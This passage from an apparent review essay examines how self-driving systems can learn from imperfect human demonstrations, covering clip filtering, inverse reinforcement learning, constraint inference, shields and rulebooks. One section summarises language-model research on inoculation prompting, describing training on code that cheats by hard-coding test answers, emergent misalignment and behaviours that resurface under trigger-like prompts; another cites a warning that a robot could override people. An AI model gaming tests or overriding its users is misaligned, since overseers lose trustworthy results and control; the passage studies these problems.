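An outcome filter keeps demonstrations that ended well, for instance without a collision or an emergency stop. It is easy to apply with sensors, but most risky driving ends well. If 70,000 of 100,000 approaches are rolling stops, and one rolling stop in 1,000 leads to a near miss, the filter deletes 70 demonstrations and lowers the share of rolling stops from 70% to 69.98%. It also deletes demonstrations of drivers braking hard because a child ran out, which a car ought to copy. As Zhou and Li's grid world showed, a learner trained only on successful runs may never learn what to avoid.

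A rule filter applies the same test to every clip, and outsiders can repeat it. But it has the same faults as the rule, so it removes clips of drivers who cross a solid line to make room for a cyclist. It can also distort the mix of traffic. Waymo recorded a third to a half of free-flowing vehicles speeding. A filter for legal speed would delete these vehicles but hardly any of the cars stuck in a queue, so the network would train on too many examples of following slow traffic and too few of driving on open roads.

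A human grader can make exceptions for the cyclist and the child. But the standard then becomes the grader's own judgment, which changes with the instructions and the wording of the question.

### Keeping the bad examples and marking them

Engineers can also keep every demonstration and give each one a label, m, of good or bad. The policy becomes π(a|s, m), the probability of an action given the situation and the label. The label varies from clip to clip in training, and engineers fix it at "good" on the road. Wichers and colleagues list Korbak and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) among earlier work that conditioned language models on tokens or instructions in this way. They note that such methods need labels separating wanted from unwanted outputs, so someone still has to grade the examples.

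In the stop sign example, marking has two advantages over deletion. The network still learns how to steer and slow at an empty junction from the 67 drivers who rolled through on a clear road. The mark also predicts the driver's action in all 100 approaches, while cross traffic predicts it in 94, so the network predicts actions more accurately by using the mark. However, if every driver had stopped for crossing cars and rolled otherwise, traffic alone would predict every action. The network could then learn to ignore the mark and roll through empty junctions even when set to "good".

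Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, marks bad examples in ordinary language. During training, engineers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour that the examples contain, and they remove this instruction before the model is used. In the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, every training solution cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test, and the model was instructed to write code that would pass only that test.

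Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that asking for the unwanted behaviour makes the bad example less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general. The cloning objective gives this explanation some support. For a single predicted word, the push that an example gives to the model's raw score for that word is 1 − π, where π is the probability the model already assigned to it. If the instruction raises π from 0.02 to 0.90, the push drops from 0.98 to 0.10.

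Tan and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half and left the French half unchanged, the model reliably answered in French. This test is their closest to clip grading, because they marked only the unwanted part of a mixed dataset.

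They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of misconduct starts to show others. Adding the single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this spread in three datasets. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code, probably because the line described general malice and did not mention code. Whoever writes such a line therefore decides which part of the bad example the model should discard.

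Wichers and colleagues got encouraging but uneven results. On the coding task, two of their four instructions produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. With the restaurant reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a test of flattery, though, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. In general, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training worked better. On the coding task, however, the instructions worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat, so surprise probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

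*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production training with reinforcement learning. The paper also lists drawbacks. Inoculation works poorly when no prompt can elicit the behaviour, as when a safety-trained model refuses to produce hate speech, and it can also suppress wanted traits. Most seriously, the unwanted behaviour stays in the model and becomes conditional. Prompts that share keywords with the training instruction, or even negate it, can bring the behaviour back.

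Riché and colleagues instead train a small set of add-on weights on the bad behaviour alone, attach them unchanged during the main training, and remove them afterwards. In their tests, the basic version produced far fewer of these accidental triggers, but it retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Their averages are too uncertain to show how much better the new methods are overall.

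These experiments all used language models. A driving policy that takes no text would need another kind of mark, which would carry the same risk. A car trained on rolling stops marked "bad" has learned to perform them when the mark is present, and perhaps in situations that resemble it.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Before engineers can delete or mark bad clips, somebody has to decide which clips are bad. The label can be factual ("Did the car leave enough room?") or normative ("Did the driver break the rule about leaving enough room?"). We would expect the two answers to agree, since the rule depends only on whether the car left enough room.

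Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people judge items differently when asked whether certain features are present than when asked whether a rule has been broken. They wrote a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 online workers judged every item under each of two conditions. In the factual condition, workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any of the three. In the normative condition, workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

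Workers found fewer violations when they judged the violation directly. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers' answers differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. They differed for 63% of the meals whose features people already disagreed about.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. It remained when they told the factual group what the judgement was for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, when they asked about compliance instead of violation, and when they asked for the reasons before the verdict. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone.

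The gap carried over into trained models. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts and more likely to classify an innocent item as a violation. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the forum comments, training a small language model on normative instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, whereas using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by 2.1%.

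Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the normative label is the right target for a system that is supposed to judge as people do. It is less clearly right for choosing driving clips. Leniency makes sense when a mistaken verdict would punish somebody, but rejecting a clip punishes no driver. If a grader accepts a doubtful manoeuvre, any harm falls on the people who later meet a car that copies it. A developer might reasonably want the stricter factual labels for choosing clips, even though they match human verdicts less well. The workers and codes in the study had nothing to do with driving, so the size of the gap could be quite different for traffic rules.

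### What experienced drivers called reasonable

Graders can also compare two ways of driving, so they don't have to decide where to draw the line between good and bad. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), most of them at the self-driving company Motional, built a dataset this way in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five annotators watched pairs of videos from the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving, giving 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. Every annotator had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, which excluded people who only walk or cycle.

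The choices were often between imperfect drives. On average, a drive broke four of the 14 rules the researchers scored, which included rules on collisions, clearance, lane-keeping and speed. Only about 4% of drives broke none.

They used the annotators' choices to test a rulebook, a set of driving rules ranked by priority, which experts had written without seeing the data. They compared it with models trained on the choices, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, so they used a single decision tree to rank those.

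| Annotators on the majority side | Pairs | Random forest correct | Rulebook plus tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Annotators were close to unanimous on 45% of pairs and close to evenly split on 11%. Helou and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it matched a label calculated from all the annotators' choices. The median annotator matched those labels 84.1% of the time, the random forest 82.3% and the rulebook with its tree 78.4%. The experts' rules came close to the median annotator without any training on the annotators' choices.

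The random forest and the rulebook made different kinds of errors. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user in one drive and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook gave the same result because it ranks collisions with people as the worst violation. The random forest chose the opposite, although it had learned from the same crowd of annotators. The rulebook failed on a pair in which one drive passed much too close to a vehicle and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the slight straying, but the rulebook rejected it because it ranks staying on the correct side of the road above keeping a safe distance from vehicles.

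The scenarios had no stop signs, traffic lights or bicycles, so the crowd's views on rolling stops are unknown. Its views on speeding are uncertain because, as Helou and colleagues concede, people find it hard to judge speed from a simulation. The method also turns each set of votes into a single label, so training does not distinguish a pair that split the annotators 55 to 45 from a unanimous one. A developer who kept the vote shares could at least see which of the car's habits had only narrow majority support.

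### Copying a judge or predicting a defendant

Engineers can train a model on what happened after a decision instead of on anyone's opinion of it. For example, after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. One model could learn to predict the judge's decision from the case file. This is called behavioural cloning, and the model picks up the judge's severity and prejudices along with the judge's skill. Another model could learn to predict whether a released defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime. Its predictions can contradict the judge's decisions, but somebody has to choose which outcome to predict and how to measure it. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that COMPAS, a widely debated tool for predicting reoffending, learned from rearrests, which are a biased measure of new crimes.

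The outcome is also missing for everyone the judge jailed. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss their court date. If the judge had released all 100, anywhere from 14 to 44 could have missed it, because we don't know what the other 30 would have done. They may not have behaved like released defendants with similar files, since the judge may have jailed them for something the file omits, such as how they answered questions in court.

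Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this in New York City cases by using differences between judges. If chance largely determines who hears a case, strict and lenient judges face similar defendants. Suppose the strict judge releases 70 out of 100 and the lenient one releases 90. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, jail the 20 rated riskiest by the model, and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. The records contain every outcome needed for this comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime. The comparison cannot test whether the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have been safe to release.

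Driving records have the same gap, because a clip of a full stop does not show what would have happened if the driver had rolled through. In the stop-sign table, 27 of the 30 drivers who stopped had a car crossing in front of them, while 67 of the 70 who rolled had a clear road. Near misses could easily be more common among the drivers who stopped, and a model trained only on those outcomes might rate stopping as more dangerous than rolling through.

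## Inferring goals and limits from flawed behaviour

Drivers' behaviour depends on their goals and on how well they pursue them. A driver who misjudges a gap in traffic still wants to cross safely, so a car that adopted this goal without copying the manoeuvre would not repeat the mistake. Zhou and Li's grid-world learner is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the goal as a reward function that scores each way of driving.

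### How a habit becomes a preference

No sensible reward function makes every recorded action the best one available, because the same driver may stop at a sign one day and roll through it the next. The maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, therefore assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

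P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z.

Here ξ is a trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions), and R(ξ) is the total reward it earns. Z is the sum of e^(βR) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the driver picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the driver approaches a perfect optimiser.

At the stop sign where 70% of drivers rolled and 30% stopped, dividing one probability by the other cancels Z. With β = 1, this leaves

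R(roll) − R(stop) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The model has no term for bad habits, so it treats the habit as a preference for rolling. A policy that maximises the inferred reward will roll every time.

The recordings determine only the product of β and R. If β is 2, the advantage of rolling is 0.42. The same traffic could come from consistent drivers with a mild preference for rolling or from erratic drivers with a strong one.

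Engineers usually build the reward from weighted features, such as the time a trip takes or the distance to other cars. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a fitting rule that adjusts the weights until the model's trajectories have the same average features as the recorded ones. If time is the only feature and rolling saves three seconds, each second is worth about 0.28. Running a red light that has 30 seconds left would then be worth 8.5, and the model would put the odds of a driver running it at about 4,800 to 1. Recordings made at red lights would expose the error, and the engineers would add a feature for the lights, but they would have no recordings to expose a similar error in a situation that the data doesn't cover.

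### Two drivers who behave alike

A driver who rolls through a stop sign may want to save time, or may mean to stop and fail out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's errors. The observed policy is π = p(R).

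Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Even a complete record of someone's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal.

That planner is absurd, but realistic ones cause the same trouble. Let ΔR be how much a driver prefers rolling to stopping, and let b be the pull of habit towards rolling. If habit simply adds to preference, then

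ln(P(roll)/P(stop)) = ΔR + b,

and the recordings reveal only the sum.

| | Preference for rolling (ΔR) | Pull of habit (b) | Sum | A car pursuing this driver's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save time | +0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | Rolls |
| Means to stop | −1.00 | +1.85 | 0.85 | Stops |

More recordings would give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 but would not separate it into its parts. Recordings from new situations may not help either. For example, both drivers might stop whenever a police car is parked at the junction, the first to avoid a fine and the second because the police car interrupts the habit.

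When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a goal paired with a planner, which turns the goal into actions, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They found that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves the same way regardless. In another, the person wants exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. In a third, the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. Each pair takes little more code to describe than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds little code, so a driver who wants to arrive safely is about as simple to describe as one who wants to crash but chooses actions that prevent it.

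A believable account of human error is probably longer, because it would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is longer, and their results on simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. The first theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture or on the choice of language.

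### What could tell them apart

Armstrong and Mindermann think that learning goals from people may be possible, but conclude that it requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

The maximum-entropy model already makes such an assumption by setting b to zero. Other researchers have built in specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This can attribute some of the 0.85 to error instead of the goal, but somebody first has to decide that impatience is an error, and a driver who is late for work may not consider it one.

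Engineers could also ask drivers what they want. They would then have to assume that drivers' answers reflect their goals better than their driving does, but some drivers will give whichever answer sounds respectable. Answers are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

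Corrections are useful because they show which moments matter to the driver. When Musk tapped the accelerator at a four-way stop, he was objecting to something specific. But he might have wanted a bolder car in general, or he might have been impatient for a few seconds, and impatience may be what makes people roll through stop signs. The absence of a correction is ambiguous too, because a driver who leaves the pedals alone may approve of the manoeuvre or may not be paying attention.

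A more ambitious idea is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. These exactly opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program whose parts were accurately named, her code would show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, but nobody has labelled the parts of a driver's brain in this way.

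In practice, people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, which engineers could try to build into a system. This should work well for errors of skill, since almost everyone would accept that a driver who hit a bollard did not want to. It will work less well for rolling stops and speeding, where people disagree about whether the behaviour is a mistake. The theorem therefore limits developers most in these disputed cases, where they most need an answer.

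A wrong assumption can also give a machine a reason to override people. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. A car built to treat every rolling stop as a mistake would have a reason to ignore the driver pressing the accelerator.

### Inferring a rule from what nobody does

Constraint inference starts from a known goal and looks for the limits on how people pursue it. If drivers want to arrive quickly and yet always pass up a quicker manoeuvre, there is probably a rule against it. Scobee and Sastry add a set of forbidden actions and states, C, to the maximum-entropy model:

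P(ξ | C) = e^(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ respects C, and 0 if it does not.

Z(C) adds up only the permitted trajectories. Forbidding a high-reward trajectory makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of every remaining trajectory. The algorithm therefore searches for the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

Suppose 90% of drivers would roll through a stop sign to save time if no rule forbade it, but all 20 recorded drivers stopped. Without a rule, the probability that all 20 would stop is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. With a rule against rolling, it is 1, so the algorithm infers the rule.

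Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They first recorded people crossing the empty space, to learn the ordinary goal, and then inferred from the new paths which squares people were avoiding. The algorithm located the obstacle but also wrongly marked three free squares. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on one diagonal move, because agents heading for the goal would rarely have made that move anyway. Similarly, a system that learns from drivers is unlikely to discover a rule that no driver is tempted to break.

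The engineers' choices also affect the result. If the algorithm can forbid anything, the explanation that best fits the recordings is always that everything absent from them is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version with an adjustable penalty on the number of constraints. Engineers usually have to supply the reward too, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. For example, drivers who always stop may be obeying a rule, or they may prefer to be careful.

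Even a correctly inferred limit may suit only the vehicles in the recordings. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover every state from which failure has become unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For a car approaching a wall, this includes any position and speed from which the brakes can no longer stop it in time. A lorry with weaker brakes reaches that point sooner, so engineers cannot simply give it the car's limits.

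### One driver who breaks the rule

The formula gives a probability of zero to any trajectory that breaks a constraint. If 999 drivers stop at a stop sign and one rolls through, the whole set of recordings has zero probability under a full-stop rule, so the algorithm must reject the rule. Scobee and Sastry say that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that it may otherwise learn a weaker one. It could not infer a speed limit lower than the speed of the fastest car in the data. Because speeding is so common, recordings of ordinary traffic are unsuitable unless somebody removes the violations first, which requires knowing the rule.

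Scobee and Sastry leave a softer version of their method to future work. It could assume that drivers break a rule with some small probability ε. If ε is 1%, a single rolling stop in 1,000 approaches doesn't rule out the full-stop rule, which explains the recordings far better than no rule does.

The stop sign with 70 rolls and 30 stops is harder. Suppose again that 90% of drivers would roll if there were no rule. If the engineers set ε at 30%, the recordings are more probable without a rule than with one. At 50%, they are more probable with the rule. The result changes at about 43%, so whether the algorithm finds a rule depends on how much lawbreaking the engineers expect. They could estimate ε from the recordings, but the best fit would be 70%, which would mean that most drivers break the rule.

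Another option is to assign a penalty to violations. If drivers would roll 90% of the time without the rule, the inferred advantage of rolling is ln 9, or 2.20. With the rule, they roll 70% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.85, so the inferred penalty for breaking the rule is the difference, 1.35. Because the penalty is smaller than the original advantage, a car that maximises the total will roll every time, even though the algorithm has correctly detected that the rule restrains drivers.

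### Shared limits, different goals

Drivers at a junction want to go to different places, and engineers rarely know each driver's reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the need to know it in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes only that all demonstrators stay within the same limits and that each limit caps a weighted sum of measurable features. It infers these limits from the demonstrations.

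Suppose one safe driver spends four seconds per trip over the speed limit and never follows too closely. Another never speeds but spends six seconds per trip too close to the car in front. If both are within every safety limit, so is any weighted average of the two, such as two seconds of speeding and three of close following. CoCoRL accepts all such averages and rejects everything else, including four seconds of speeding together with six of close following. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The safety limits apply to expected totals, so a policy that satisfies them can still exceed them on a particular trip.

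The CoCoRL experiments used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers optimised for different goals under shared constraints. In one test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to cope with aggressive ones. It stayed safe throughout, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When the optimiser found no acceptable policy, the car waited safely in front of the intersection but did not cross it.

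Crashes lowered the reward, and policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them. But the policies ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward, and they broke the constraints much more often when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the learned penalty was no longer the right size for the new task. For example, a penalty of 1.35 deters a shortcut worth 1 but not one worth 2.20.

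CoCoRL also depends on safe demonstrations. One reckless driver would expand the set of behaviour it accepts, whereas one rolling stop makes Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discard the rule. If the reckless driver spent 40 seconds over the limit, CoCoRL would accept 40 seconds, along with every average of that driver's behaviour and the careful drivers'. The practical version builds the set by repeatedly adding the demonstration furthest from those already in it, so it would probably add an extreme violation early. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption of safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

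### Doing better than the demonstrators

A ranking can show a learner in which direction to improve. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, starts from demonstrations that somebody has ordered from worst to best. For any two of them, A and B, it models the probability that B ranks higher as

e^(R(B)) / (e^(R(A)) + e^(R(B))),

and trains the reward function to make the given order likely.

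Suppose three drivers pass a stop sign at 15, 10 and 5 km/h, and the slower drivers are ranked higher. A reward that falls steadily with speed fits this ranking and is highest at 0 km/h, so a car could learn to stop even though none of the drivers did. This works if the ranking reflects the right goal and if the quality that set the best demonstration apart is still an improvement when taken further. If hurried passengers had ranked the faster drivers higher, the same method would teach the car to pass the sign at more than 15 km/h. Even with the slower drivers ranked higher, the car would not learn from these demonstrations to move off again after stopping.

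D-REX, by the same group, needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier driving is worse. That assumption is reasonable for steering but unreliable for norms. A clone that rolls 70% of the time will roll only about half the time when its choice between rolling and stopping is random. Rolling therefore becomes rarer as the driving gets worse, so the algorithm would probably attribute some of the better performance to rolling. If only 30% of the drivers had rolled, noise would make rolling more common and the algorithm would learn the opposite, so in both cases it would favour what most drivers did.

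Failed demonstrations can also guide a learner. Zhou and Li, for example, fed unsafe policies back to their learner as negative examples. Examples of driving labelled as unwanted work similarly, by lowering the reward for whatever distinguishes them from good driving. The label does not identify which feature was at fault, so if every bad clip shows a rolling stop in the rain, the algorithm may penalise rain. Pairs of clips that differ in only one respect are much more informative.

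Some recent work assumes that demonstrators are competent but hampered. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who take inefficient routes because they control a robot through a restrictive interface. Its method learns how close each state is to the goal, then lets the robot look for faster routes. This is sensible for a robot arm, but on the road, a driver's full stop also looks inefficient. Constraint inference would treat the delay as evidence of a rule, while a method built for hampered demonstrators might remove it, and the recordings do not show which interpretation is correct.

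*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators, without assuming that any of them is optimal, to find the set of reward functions that could explain them all. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this set stays unlimited without an assumption about how the demonstrators fall short.

### Choosing among driving styles

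Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, objects that rankings are poorly suited to driving. Large traffic datasets have no quality labels, and Koev argues that differences in style reflect legitimate preferences rather than errors to filter out. The claim about style is plausible for how readily a driver gives way but less so for running a red light, so the argument requires a view about which differences are legitimate.

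Koev lets the designer choose the style. One part of the reward, r_env, covers the car's own progress, and the other, r_social, covers its effect on nearby vehicles. The second part is positive when the car slows down for approaching traffic and negative when it forces others to brake. An angle α sets the balance between the two:

R = cos(α) · r_env + sin(α) · r_social.

An angle sets how much weight the car's own progress gets relative to its effect on others. At 0° only its own progress counts, at 90° only its effect on others counts, and at 45° both count equally. The IQ-Learn algorithm infers a reward from all the demonstrations, and an added term shifts that reward towards the designer's target.

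The demonstrations came in equal parts from simulated egoistic, prosocial and altruistic drivers. Koev trained every policy on this mixture and tested each one at a simulated intersection.

| Target | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Egoistic (0°) | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial (45°) | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic (90°) | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The target clearly changed the behaviour, but the figures do not show that consideration for others made driving much safer. The altruistic car avoided collisions mainly by not crossing. The egoistic policy had about 53 collisions for every 100 arrivals, and the prosocial one had about 50. The simulated experts collided in 25–29% of runs, so none of these policies is close to acceptable on a road. The social score also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists.

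Koev had planned to mix in malicious demonstrations but ran out of time, so the experiments do not show whether a chosen target would protect a car from learning deliberate violations. The method does provide a number that outsiders can inspect and compare with the car's behaviour. Koev writes that choosing how considerate a car must be is "not a calibration decision but a political one".

All of these methods rely on an assumption about the demonstrators that comes from somebody's judgement.

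| Method | What it assumes about demonstrators | Whose judgement supplies the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | They choose better options more often, and their habits are preferences | Engineers, who also choose the features |
| Inferring goals with a model of error | They make particular kinds of mistake | Researchers, who decide which patterns are mistakes |
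| Hard constraints (Scobee and Sastry) | They pursue a known goal and never break the rule | Engineers, who set the goal, and whoever screened the demonstrations |
| Soft constraints | They break the rule at a tolerable rate, or whenever it is worth the cost | Engineers, who set the rate or the goal that the cost is weighed against |
| CoCoRL (Lindner and colleagues) | Their goals differ, but they all stay within the same limits | Whoever judged the demonstrations safe |
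| T-REX | Some drive better than others, in a known order | The people who rank them |
| D-REX | They drive better than a noisy copy of themselves | The method's designers |
| Failed or unwanted demonstrations | The labelled examples show what to avoid | The people who label them |
| Chosen social target (Koev) | Their styles differ legitimately | The designer who sets the angle |

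## Written rules as limits, and when to break them

The traffic code sets speed limits and defines what a solid line means, so developers can write these rules into the system instead of inferring them from how people drive. The system can then learn the rest of its driving. Developers still have to decide how strictly the car must follow each rule, and what it should do when obeying one rule means breaking another or endangering someone.

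### Penalties and shields

The simplest way to enforce a written rule is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the policy breaks it. Suppose the policy loses 10 points for crossing a solid line and 0.1 for each second of delay. If it maximises its total reward, it will wait behind an obstacle when it expects a delay of less than 100 seconds and cross the line when it expects a longer one. In general, it will break the rule whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty. A penalty of a million points would stop nearly all crossings, including those that prevent a crash, unless the penalty for crashing were even larger.

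A shield removes the option of breaking a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build one from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, G(red → ¬cross) means that the car never crosses the stop line while the light is red. They suggest using the method to keep a car in the correct lane, stop it at red lights and keep it within the speed limit.

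The shield has to do more than forbid the final act, because a car doing 50 km/h two metres from a red light can't stop in time. The engineers write a simplified model of the surroundings and treat driving as a game against them. They find every state from which the car can keep the rule for ever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield then allows an action only if it is certain to keep the car in one of these states. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Once its valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds and may let in two litres a second, so the shield keeps the valve shut whenever the tank holds more than 93 litres.

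A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions, or it can check the policy's chosen action and replace it if it is not permitted. If the shield replaces actions during training, engineers can either penalise the policy for the blocked choice or credit that choice with the reward the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the policy no reason to stop choosing unlawful actions. A penalty discourages them but may not eliminate them, so the shield is still needed on the road. The shield's guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as its model allows, so it does not hold on ice if the model assumes dry roads.

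Shields can also work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields with different thresholds for the risk that an agent on a slippery grid will slide into lava. Somebody has to choose the threshold, as with the caps in Zhou and Li's grid world.

The rules in a shield only list things that must never happen. If one of them is "never cross a solid line", a car can comply by waiting indefinitely behind an abandoned van.

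### Ranking the rules

A rulebook resolves conflicts between rules by ordering them by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The method doesn't exclude any option in advance, because sometimes every option breaks a rule and the car still has to act.

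Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x breaks less badly. With a complete ranking, this means comparing the outcomes on the top rule and moving down the list only to settle ties.

Suppose a delivery van is double-parked in a self-driving car's lane. The centre line is solid, and another car is coming the other way. The self-driving car could stay in its lane and pass 0.3 m from the van, but the rulebook requires 1 m.

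| Option | Collision | Stuck behind van | Crosses line | Clearance shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 m |
| Cross the line now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three different rankings of these four rules give three different answers.

| Ranking, from the top | Best option |
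|---|---|
| Collision, stuck, clearance, line | Let the oncoming car pass, then cross |
| Collision, stuck, line, clearance | Squeeze past inside the lane |
| Collision, line, clearance, stuck | Stay behind the van |

Censi and colleagues found the same contrast when they planned paths round a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle when the order was reversed. The rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested also ranked lane-keeping above clearance, contrary to their annotators' preference.

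Developers can also leave clearance and the line unranked. Squeezing past and crossing after the oncoming car has passed are then incomparable, so the planning software may do either. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage where nobody minds about the details. Here, though, the software would be choosing between breaking the law and passing within 30 cm of a van whose driver may be about to step out.

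Strict ranking has another drawback: the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference lower down. If the "stuck" rule counted seconds of delay, the car would squeeze past under the top ranking in the table too, to save the few seconds of waiting for the oncoming car. And if the collision rule measured the probability of a crash, the car would stay behind the van even on an empty road whenever crossing was riskier by one in a billion. Weighted penalties have the opposite fault. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 0.1 for each second of delay, the car will accept a 0.1% chance of a collision to save ten seconds. A ranking becomes workable if risks below some threshold count as zero, but then someone has to choose the threshold as well.

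The order of the rules affects what a car does even when a crash is certain. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and facing the wrong way. The car needed about 13 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there harder, in a collision for which the other driver would be to blame.

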